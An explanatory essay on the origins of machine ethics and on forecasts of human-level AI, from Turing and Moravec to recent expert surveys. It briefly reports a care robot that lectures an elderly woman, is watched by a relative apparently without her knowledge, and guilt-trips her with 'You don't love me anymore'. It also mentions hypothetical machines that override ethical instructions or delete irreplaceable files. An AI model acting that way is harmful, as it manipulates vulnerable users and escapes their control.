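# Expectations of highly intelligent AI and the growth of research on robot morality

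## What is research on robot morality, and why is its growth linked to AI forecasts?

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should act and how to build machines that act that way. The field formed in the early 2000s, when philosophers and computer scientists began holding meetings and publishing collections on the subject, and it has grown considerably since. Many people attribute that growth to the expectation that highly intelligent AI will arrive soon. An experiment with three robots is a fair example of the field's work.

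The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, described a robot with a "consequence engine", a program that predicts how each action the robot could take would affect it and anyone nearby. If a nearby human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it chose an action that was safe for itself. Otherwise it chose the action least dangerous to the human, even if it risked a collision. To test this, Winfield and two colleagues placed a virtual hole on the laboratory floor and sent a second robot, which stood in for a person and could not sense the hole, straight towards it. Every time, the first robot left its route to intercept the second, triggering the second robot's collision avoidance and turning it away from the hole.

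Then they added another stand-in, so that two "people" were heading for the hole at about the same time. They gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because Winfield thought that ethicists rather than engineers should decide it. In 33 runs, the robot saved one stand-in 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It had time to save one in those 14 runs, but videos showed that it started towards one stand-in, detected the other, changed course and lost the time it needed.

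In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) imagined an out-of-control driverless train with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and asked whether its software should take that difference into account. Driverless trains in 2006 could not weigh such differences. The case adapts the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967.

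### Machine ethics and its neighbours

Allen and colleagues described machine ethics as the attempt to give computers and robots the ability to make moral decisions. They set aside whether a machine can be a genuine moral agent, with intentions and free will, and saw the engineering task as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. An artificial moral agent in this sense is a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it chooses what to do.

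Computer ethics, an older field, concerns what people do with their computers. If a hospital clerk looks up a neighbour's medical records, the clerk has done something wrong and the computer is just the means. In an example from Allen and colleagues, by contrast, the behaviour in question is the program's own, because a search engine collects legally private data without the knowledge of the person who typed the query.

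In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited in 2011, the computer scientist and philosopher Anderson and Anderson also distinguished between machines used as tools and machines that work unsupervised, and explained why the difference matters in practice. The person using a tool is responsible for using it properly. Supervising an autonomous machine constantly would remove the benefit of its autonomy, so the safeguards have to be built into the machine. This is fairly easy for a cash dispenser because its designers can list in advance everything it might do, which isn't possible for a robot that looks after elderly people.

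Robot ethics usually means the study of how people build, use and treat robots, for instance whether a care home may let a companion robot replace visitors. But the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), used the term for what most others call machine ethics. Moor also counted software without a body as a robot, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses the word only for physical machines that move. Moor's wider sense suits this literature better because so much of it deals with programs.

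Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers, their users or humanity as a whole intend or value. It overlaps with machine ethics, but success can mean different things in the two fields. An assistant that helps its user plan a burglary is aligned with that user, but few people in machine ethics would consider it a success. The fields overlap much more when alignment researchers aim at the values of humanity rather than the wishes of one user.

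### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor (2006) also gave the field its best-known classification, which describes four kinds of machine. A machine can belong to more than one kind. The classification is still in use; for example, Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed it against the European Union's AI Act.

- An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
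- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine pays out the right amount, checks that the account holds enough money and often caps daily withdrawals.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example was a hypothetical disaster-relief robot that decides whom to help first.
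- A full ethical agent does all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

The important step for the field is from implicit to explicit ethical agents. Anderson and Anderson explained it by analogy with chess. A chess program represents the position, identifies the legal moves and rates them by how well they serve the goal of checkmate. An explicit ethical agent would likewise represent a situation, identify the possible actions and rate them by an ethical theory.

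Most researchers in machine ethics have aimed at explicit agents. In 2006, Moor called building them a current research challenge, and he later recommended them as the target because they would be sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Susan Leigh Anderson called such a machine the ultimate goal of the field. Several contributors to the Andersons' collection, however, were uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

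For a long time, few people built robots with moral principles. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts, the Andersons' and Winfield's own, that had put even limited moral principles into real robots. The rest of the work was theory or simulation. Winfield's hole-avoiding robot is arguably a very modest explicit agent, because it predicts outcomes and ranks them by how safe they leave a human. But its rule covers little beyond bodily safety, and Winfield did not claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. The boundary between implicit and explicit agents is also unclear when a neural network learns ethical behaviour from examples, without any stated principle.

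### Levels of AI, and what a forecast year means

An explicit ethical agent does not have to be as intelligent as a person. The forecasts that people link to the growth of machine ethics concern far more capable systems, which forecasters call by several names.

Human-level AI is the loosest term, and covers any AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but forecasters define it in very different ways. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).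 The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of forecasters, set a higher bar, requiring AI to outdo the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median year for that was 2050, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The two groups also differ in membership, so the definitions may not account for the whole gap. Lee criticized the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, for predicting "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, because nobody can score such a prediction a year later.

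High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a more exact meaning, at least in the surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, HLMI exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical tasks such as plumbing as well as cognitive ones such as proving theorems. AI Impacts asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses the same abbreviation for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work.

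Forecasts can differ widely between similar questions, even when the terms are carefully defined. AI Impacts asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be possible, and also when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people, which sounds like nearly the same thing. In the latest round, respondents gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported, and the survey team could not clearly explain the gap.

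Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Forecasts of superintelligence are separate from forecasts of human-level AI, since someone can expect human-level AI within ten years and still doubt that superintelligence will follow.

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. Forecasters usually state it as the year by which they think it is 50% likely to have arrived. To collect timelines, AI Impacts asks some respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and others for the probability that it will happen by a given year.

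The median summarises the forecasts of a whole group. Suppose five forecasters give 2028, 2031, 2040, 2060 and 2100 as their 50% years. The median is the middle answer, 2040. If the most sceptical forecaster said 2500 instead, the median would stay at 2040, while the average would rise by 80 years. A median of 2040 therefore means that the middle forecaster thinks arrival by 2040 is about as likely as later arrival or none at all. Two of the five think 2040 is too early.

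*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of when an AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Researchers call the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate its time horizon. The median expert gave a 50% probability of 2030 or earlier. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, and 2037 among the public. These differences make a median year hard to interpret without knowing which group gave it.

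### Two explanations of the field's growth

The common explanation goes like this. AI improved fast, people concluded that highly intelligent machines were close, and scholars therefore began to work on how such machines should behave. Told in one breath it sounds like a single claim, but it contains three:

1. The capabilities of AI rose quickly.
2. People came to expect highly intelligent machines soon.
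3. Scholars took up robot morality because of that expectation.

Each of these claims could be true while the next is false. Capabilities can improve without changing anyone's forecast if people already expected the improvement. Forecasts can shorten among the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveys but not among the philosophers, lawyers and roboticists who write about machine morality. Scholars can also share an expectation without acting on it. The claim about scholars' motives is the hardest to establish, because a correlation between forecasts and publications does not show that one caused the other. Funding, press coverage or a fatal accident could also have drawn people into the field. Better evidence would be the reasons scholars gave at the time, whether forecasts changed before or after publications did, and the kind of machine the publications were about.

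The main rival explanation is that machine autonomy, rather than forecasts about AI, raised the question of robot morality. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to act for a time without a person directing each step, and it does not take much intelligence. Anderson and Anderson contrasted an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a Roomba, which moves around the room by itself.

Anderson and Anderson also described a demonstration video of a robot that did little more than set and give reminders. The robot asked an elderly woman whether she had taken her medication, had her show it the empty pillbox and lectured her on the importance of taking it. A relative watched over the internet, and nothing indicated that she knew. When she had guests and sent the robot away, it replied, "You don't love me anymore." Anderson and Anderson found paternalism, a likely breach of privacy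 and a false promise of affection in this very simple product. If it is typical, the arrival of such machines was enough to start the field, without any forecast of human-level AI. Allen and colleagues took a similar position in 2006, when they wrote that they were "not futurists".

If expectations of highly intelligent AI drove the growth in research on robot morality, publications should increase after forecasters begin to expect such AI sooner, and researchers should write about machines that rival or surpass people. If the autonomy of machines drove it, the growth should follow the arrival of driverless cars, armed drones and care robots, and researchers should write about those. Both explanations could be right, for different scholars or different decades.

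The two explanations for the field's growth are also hard to tell apart in the papers themselves. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), Anderson and Anderson justified the field by what machines "currently do and are projected to do", which fits either explanation. Vanderelst and Winfield cited Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as warning about growing autonomy in artificial agents, although all three were better known for warning about machines more intelligent than people.

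## What dates did people give for human-level AI before 2016, and how reliable were they?

People have put dates on human-level AI since about 1950, half a century before machine ethics became a field. By 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Many are hard to score because people often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely to judge, as Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* But several of the most famous predictions are exact enough to check.

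### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then has to decide which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

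Turing began with the storage capacity of the brain, for which estimates ranged from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the low end and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking, so 10^9 should be enough. Computers in 1950 could already have had 10^7 and were probably fast enough, so the remaining problem was the programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working for fifty years would produce 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 digits, or about 1.1 billion. He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it.

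No program fulfilled Turing's prediction by 2000. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, held five-minute conversations of the kind Turing described. When they prompted the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants took it for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person. Participants also took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, so Turing's 30% threshold was not very high. His storage estimate was far too low for the method that eventually worked. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which participants took for the human 56% of the time, has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage Turing expected.

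In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and let the conversations run longer. Only one participant mistook the language model, apparently the older GPT-4, for a person, and the researchers called it premature to claim that a model had passed. Their result is a reasonable objection to treating a pass as proof of humanlike intelligence. But Turing's forecast specified five minutes of conversation, and by that standard it came true about 25 years late.

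In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance in a test with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He never gave 2000 as a date for human-level AI.

### Simon, Good and Minsky

The next generation made bolder predictions. In 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the following ten years, which the blog Conversable Economist (2020) reprints. They predicted that a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. A computer first beat the world chess champion forty years later, and computers took even longer to prove important new theorems. The prediction about psychology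 failed, and whether the one about music came true depends on which critics you ask.

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *Intelligence is not Artificial*, a timeline of the field, dates the prediction to 1965, while *This week in The History of AI* traces it to Simon's *The New Science of Management Decision*, first published in 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and the prediction failed either way. It is one of the clearest failures on record because Simon's standard is close to what AI Impacts now calls high-level machine intelligence.

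In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. He meant a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, and nobody built one. But a forecaster who says only "more probable than not" should expect to be wrong fairly often, so this miss is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than Simon's.

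The most notorious forecast of the period is attributed to Marvin Minsky of MIT. Darrach (1970) quoted him in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person* as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius. Minsky later denied having said this. Darrach was not a careful reporter (the article calls Alan Turing "Ronald"), so the quotation is weak evidence of what Minsky believed. Darrach also checked the forecast with other AI researchers, and many thought it somewhat wishful. A common reply was "give us 15 years", which was also wrong. American Heritage reported that by 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

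### Reading a date off the price of computing

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to calculate a date. As a student in the early 1970s, he had found that a mainframe could not process stereo images in real time, and concluded that AI needed far more computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were good enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy jokingly estimated the need at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

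Moravec (1998) set out the best-known version of the calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* It has three steps:

1. The retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 instructions per second, which is a billion, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
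2. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.
3. Humanlike machines will make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when $1,000 buys that much computing. Extending the historical fall in prices gives a date in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined chess moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

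The second step is the shakiest, so it is worth seeing how much an error there would matter. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, read Moravec's graph as implying about 2.3 million MIPS for $1,000 in 2015. Getting from there to 100 million requires a 43-fold improvement, or about 5.4 doublings. Now suppose that the brain really needs a thousand times more than Moravec thought. Since 2^10 is 1,024, this adds ten doublings. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every 24 months after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. The dates come out as follows:

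| Doubling time | Year $1,000 buys Moravec's estimate | Year it buys 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2020 | 2030 |
| 18 months | 2023 | 2038 |
| 24 months | 2026 | 2046 |

A very large error in estimating the brain's computing power therefore moves the date by only ten to twenty years, as long as the price of computing keeps falling at a steady rate. The delay equals the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the estimate was too low.

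Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s, 10^13 in the mid-1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he set the target at ten times the computing power for $1,000, or 100 times as much per dollar, but he still predicted about 2030 or a little earlier because prices had begun to fall faster. The much earlier dates he had predicted, roughly the mid-1980s and then about 2000, assumed a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme or the weapons laboratories, which never happened.

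The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar extrapolation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. This gives a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, which is 200 times Moravec's figure, but fewer than eight doublings of computing power would make up the difference. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2005 he set 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans combined. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who also relied on progress in hardware, wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

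Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Grace found that computing in 2015 cost about three times what his trend implied, which is less than two doublings behind. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 80 trillion operations per second, close to his target. The thirty years Vinge predicted ended in 2023 without general superhuman intelligence, though his outer limit is still four years away. Kurzweil's 2029 prediction has already come true if a five-minute conversation is a sufficient test, and it is too early to judge his prediction for 2045.

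But these calculations only estimate when the hardware will be ready. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguished between "grind", which is progress that work and money produce at a fairly predictable rate, and insight, which nobody can schedule. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then more than 150 years old, and no one could tell when it would be solved. Extrapolating from computing power gives a date for AI only if developing AI is mostly grind, and they found that forecasters often didn't argue that it was.

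This is the same disagreement McCarthy had with Moravec. Moravec's best evidence was that robots had improved roughly in step with their computers. A computer with 1 MIPS could track a white line, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. The language models of the 2020s arguably support him, because they depend on huge amounts of computing. But building them also took new methods, and the best of them run in data centres, not on $1,000 machines.

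### What Armstrong and Sotala found, and what they got wrong

Famous predictions are a biased sample, since people remember the embarrassing ones. Armstrong and Sotala used a broader sample, a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by systematically searching the literature.

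Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year. He left the date unchanged where someone had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, so the collection mixes predictions of somewhat different things.

Of the 62 predictions labelled as coming from experts, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as coming from non-experts. The two distributions looked almost identical, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing. They also tested the "Maes–Garreau law", the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of it, which gave the idea little support.

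Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. The 62 "experts" were predictions labelled "expert authority", which roughly meant that the forecaster relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then divided the predictions by the forecaster's field.

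AI Impacts separately cleaned the data, removing duplicates and survey results among other things, which left 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives median dates for those made since 2000. The table combines these medians with Armstrong's percentages, which cover all years:

| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
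| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | about 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, although the medians for futurists and for others rest on only six predictions each. People who think AGI is close are more likely to go and work on it, so the field would look optimistic even if its members had no special information. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that the resulting bias among experts is something like decades.

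The spreadsheet error does not affect a more basic reason to doubt these forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala drew on psychological research showing that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting the first human-level AI has neither advantage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) that forecasters still had very few resolved predictions to learn from.

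### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, so the popular joke that AI is always twenty years away roughly fits only a minority of them. The median in AI Impacts' version of the data is 30 years.

The number of years people predicted it would take to reach human-level AI was only weakly related to when they made the prediction. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports a correlation of 0.13 between the two. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions. The exception was a group of six from before 1980, all of which allowed less than 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so by luck only once in 64 times.

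Even that early optimism may partly reflect who chose to speak in public. In the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 people, and their median estimate was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since. That figure is rough because the survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years, but it draws on about ten times as many people as the six statements.

AI Impacts thought that repeatedly predicting AI the same number of years away was some evidence against forecasters, but less than it seems. Suppose someone believes that AI, if it has not already arrived, has about a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then 30 years, and after ten years without AI it is still 30 years. Such a person is not being evasive, though their forecast is not very informative.

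Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions were probably as bad as the 15 they found that had already failed, because the failed ones looked much like the whole collection. AI Impacts pointed out that failed predictions should be shorter-range than average, since many long-range ones have not yet come due. By 2012, a ten-year prediction from 1990 could have failed, but a thirty-year prediction from 1990 could not, however foolish it was. If the failed predictions still look just like the whole collection, recent predictions must differ from older ones, which weakens Armstrong and Sotala's inference.

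### The first expert surveys

Public statements tend to overrepresent dramatic views because people who hold them are more eager to publish, a problem that surveys avoid. AI Impacts compared several surveys with public statements by similar people and found that about half the surveys gave later dates, with a difference on the order of a decade.

Two of the three surveys that became the standard references before 2016 were taken at conferences. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at a conference on AGI when AI would reach several milestones, and the median date for passing the Turing test was 2040. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference in Oxford for the year by which human-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The median was 2050.

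Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the same term with a stricter definition. Of the 549 people Müller and Bostrom invited, 170 replied, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2040.

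The close agreement between 2040 and 2050 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both surveys relied heavily on people attending AGI conferences, who mostly think that AGI is worth discussing. They made up the whole of the 2009 sample and 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents. Müller and Bostrom also invited the 100 most cited AI researchers as a separate group, but only 29 answered, and their median was 2050. MIRI, which had no obvious motive to play down the prospect of AI, also judged that most of the early surveys suffered from rather strong sampling bias. The early surveys are decent evidence of what people interested in AGI thought around 2010, but poor evidence of what AI researchers in general thought and almost no evidence of what philosophers or lawyers thought.

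### Fifty years of forecasts without a field

Expecting human-level AI soon was not enough to start a field of machine ethics, or the field would have started in the 1960s. Simon predicted human-level AI within twenty years, and Darrach's interviewees predicted it within fifteen. The field formed after 2000, and the median date among public predictions made since then was 2042.

Some people had already thought about the moral question. In Darrach's article, Minsky discussed programming computers to test important decisions for their value to human beings, and Darrach warned that an autonomous computer might write a program to override these "ethical" instructions. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of systems essential to society's survival. But no research field followed. The 1966 argument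 in The New York Review of Books over Simon's book *The Shape of Automation* was about whether automation would put people out of work.

Perhaps few people outside the AI laboratories believed the forecasts, and the failures of the following decades would have given them little reason to change their minds. It may also matter that the machines of the time posed no practical moral problem. Shaky, the robot in Darrach's article, understood about 100 words of written English and pushed blocks around a research institute while its designers watched, so nobody yet had to decide how it should treat strangers.

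## What reasons did the founders of machine ethics give?

The founders of machine ethics mostly justified the field by pointing to machines already in use or expected within about ten years. Few relied on a forecast of human-level AI, and one of the most prominent founders, the philosopher Colin Allen, openly doubted the boldest forecasts. But expectations about future AI did matter to some of their arguments. One founder has since said that he and his co-founder kept to immediate concerns so that other scientists would take them seriously.

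### Precursors from Asimov to 2000

Most people who hear about machine ethics think first of Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. The science journalist Waldrop (1987) recounts in *A Question of Responsibility* that the young Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their creators, so he wrote about robots that engineers had designed with safeguards.

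Asimov's laws suit fiction because they go wrong in interesting ways. In the story "Runaround", a man casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous to it. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened its third law, which tells it to protect itself. At a certain distance the order and the danger balance, and the robot runs in circles around the pool. In Anderson, Anderson and colleagues' *Towards Moral Machines* (2021), Michael Anderson remarked that Asimov seemed to spend more time on the laws' weaknesses than on their strengths. Susan Leigh Anderson objected to the laws' fixed ranking, because she thinks any duty can sometimes give way to a stronger one.

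Waldrop's article also gave the field its name. He argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think explicitly about those values. He wrote that perhaps they needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics". He suggested starting with programs that reasoned under a hierarchy of goals, some of which could be ethical. He also expected that explaining right and wrong to a computer, which knows nothing about people, would teach people something about themselves. Waldrop said the matter became more pressing as machines grew more intelligent, but his argument didn't depend on when human-level AI would arrive, because his point about built-in values applies to fairly simple programs too.

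No field formed in 1987, but a few researchers worked on parts of the problem in the 1990s. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote *Artificial Morality* (1992), about software agents that played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. He wanted to know whether agents that restrained their self-interest could do better than agents that didn't. In 1995 the computer scientist James Gips surveyed the ethical theories that a robot might follow.

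In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni raised a more practical worry about software agents that carry out errands on a computer. An agent told to free up disk space might delete files that its owner could never replace. Weld and Etzioni proposed ways of telling such an agent what it must leave undisturbed, and warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe.

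Allen entered the field in 2000 with "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", written with Gary Varner and Jason Zinser. They asked whether a machine could compute what ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require, and they proposed a moral version of the Turing test. An interrogator reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did in morally significant situations, with identifying details removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. Allen and his co-authors saw that this might be too low a standard, because people often behave badly. The Andersons later preferred to compare a machine with a trained ethicist.

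Allen mentioned no forecast when he explained, in the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, how he came to the subject. He recalled that a leading AI researcher had compiled a list of topics on which philosophers could help, including how to make a machine behave ethically. An AI journal had just invited Allen to write an article, and the topic seemed an interesting challenge. He had worked mostly on animal cognition and had taken postgraduate courses in computer science, but he was not an ethicist, so he asked Varner, a colleague who was, to write the article with him.

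### The founding events, 2004 to 2011

Michael Anderson is a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher at the University of Connecticut. Machine ethics did not yet have its own meeting in 2004, when they and the computer scientist Chris Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at an American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) workshop on organisations of software agents.

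In 2005, Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen organised the AAAI Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics. Most of the presentations were philosophical or legal. Only three had much to do with working programs, and those programs were primitive. In 2006 the Andersons edited a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which included Moor's classification of ethical agents and *Why Machine Ethics?* by Allen, Wallach and Smit.

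Allen then wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), a book for a general audience, with Wendell Wallach of Yale University's bioethics centre. Allen thought there was by then "a small explosion of interest" in the subject, partly because of new books on military robots. The Andersons' Cambridge collection followed in 2011. Many of its contributors had also written papers for the 2005 symposium, so the core of the field was still quite small.

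### The argument from machines already in use

In 2006, Allen and colleagues argued for machine ethics using examples of ordinary machines, starting with the driverless train. London Underground had tested one in 1964, and by 2006 computers were driving Central Line trains through stations, although a person still sat in the cab. Allen and colleagues expected difficult choices to become more likely as rail networks grew more complex.

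They also pointed out that robots were starting to work outside factories. Industrial robots had already killed people, but they normally came into contact only with trained workers. By 2006 there were simple robot vacuum cleaners, hospital couriers and museum guides, and companies were developing robots to help elderly people at home.

The third example happened to Allen himself. He drove from Texas to California and didn't use a particular credit card until he tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer flagged his account as suspicious because the purchase was nearly 2,000 miles from his home, with no trail of purchases leading there. Allen telephoned the company and a human agent removed the flag. He and his co-authors admitted that a tank of fuel is not usually of great moral importance, but asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused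 a relative a life-saving operation.

None of these machines is very intelligent, but they all make choices that affect people without anyone checking each one. Allen and colleagues added that hundreds of engineers may contribute to a complex system, so perhaps nobody fully understands how its parts will behave together in a new situation. The machine would therefore have to assess the possible harm itself.

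They rejected the idea that advanced robots would enslave or exterminate people. They also said they didn't know whether the technical barriers to AI were real or illusory, and they were divided on whether a computer with the right program could have a mind. Wallach expressed similar views when introducing an issue of Philosophy Now on machine morality. He found futurology fascinating but highly speculative, and expected the field to be mainly about safety and human values for the foreseeable future. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, he wrote that computers were most likely to harm large numbers of people through power grids, financial networks or weapons.

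Danielson, who reviewed *Moral Machines* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubted that such examples show a need for machines with moral abilities. Engineers often have other ways of preventing harm. A lift is in effect a robot train, but trolley problems don't arise because its enclosed shaft keeps people off the track. Surgical robots do delicate and dangerous work under a surgeon's direct control. Danielson also complained that Wallach and Allen used one word, "(ro)bots", for both physical robots and software. A power grid may have to react before a person can intervene, as in the American blackout of 2003, but a company whose software collects personal data has no such excuse for avoiding human oversight.

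This seems a strong objection, and Allen's credit card example arguably supports it, since a person on the telephone solved the problem. The argument from existing machines shows that someone has to think about how they should behave, but that the machines themselves need moral abilities only where human supervision is too slow or too expensive and designers can't keep people out of the way.

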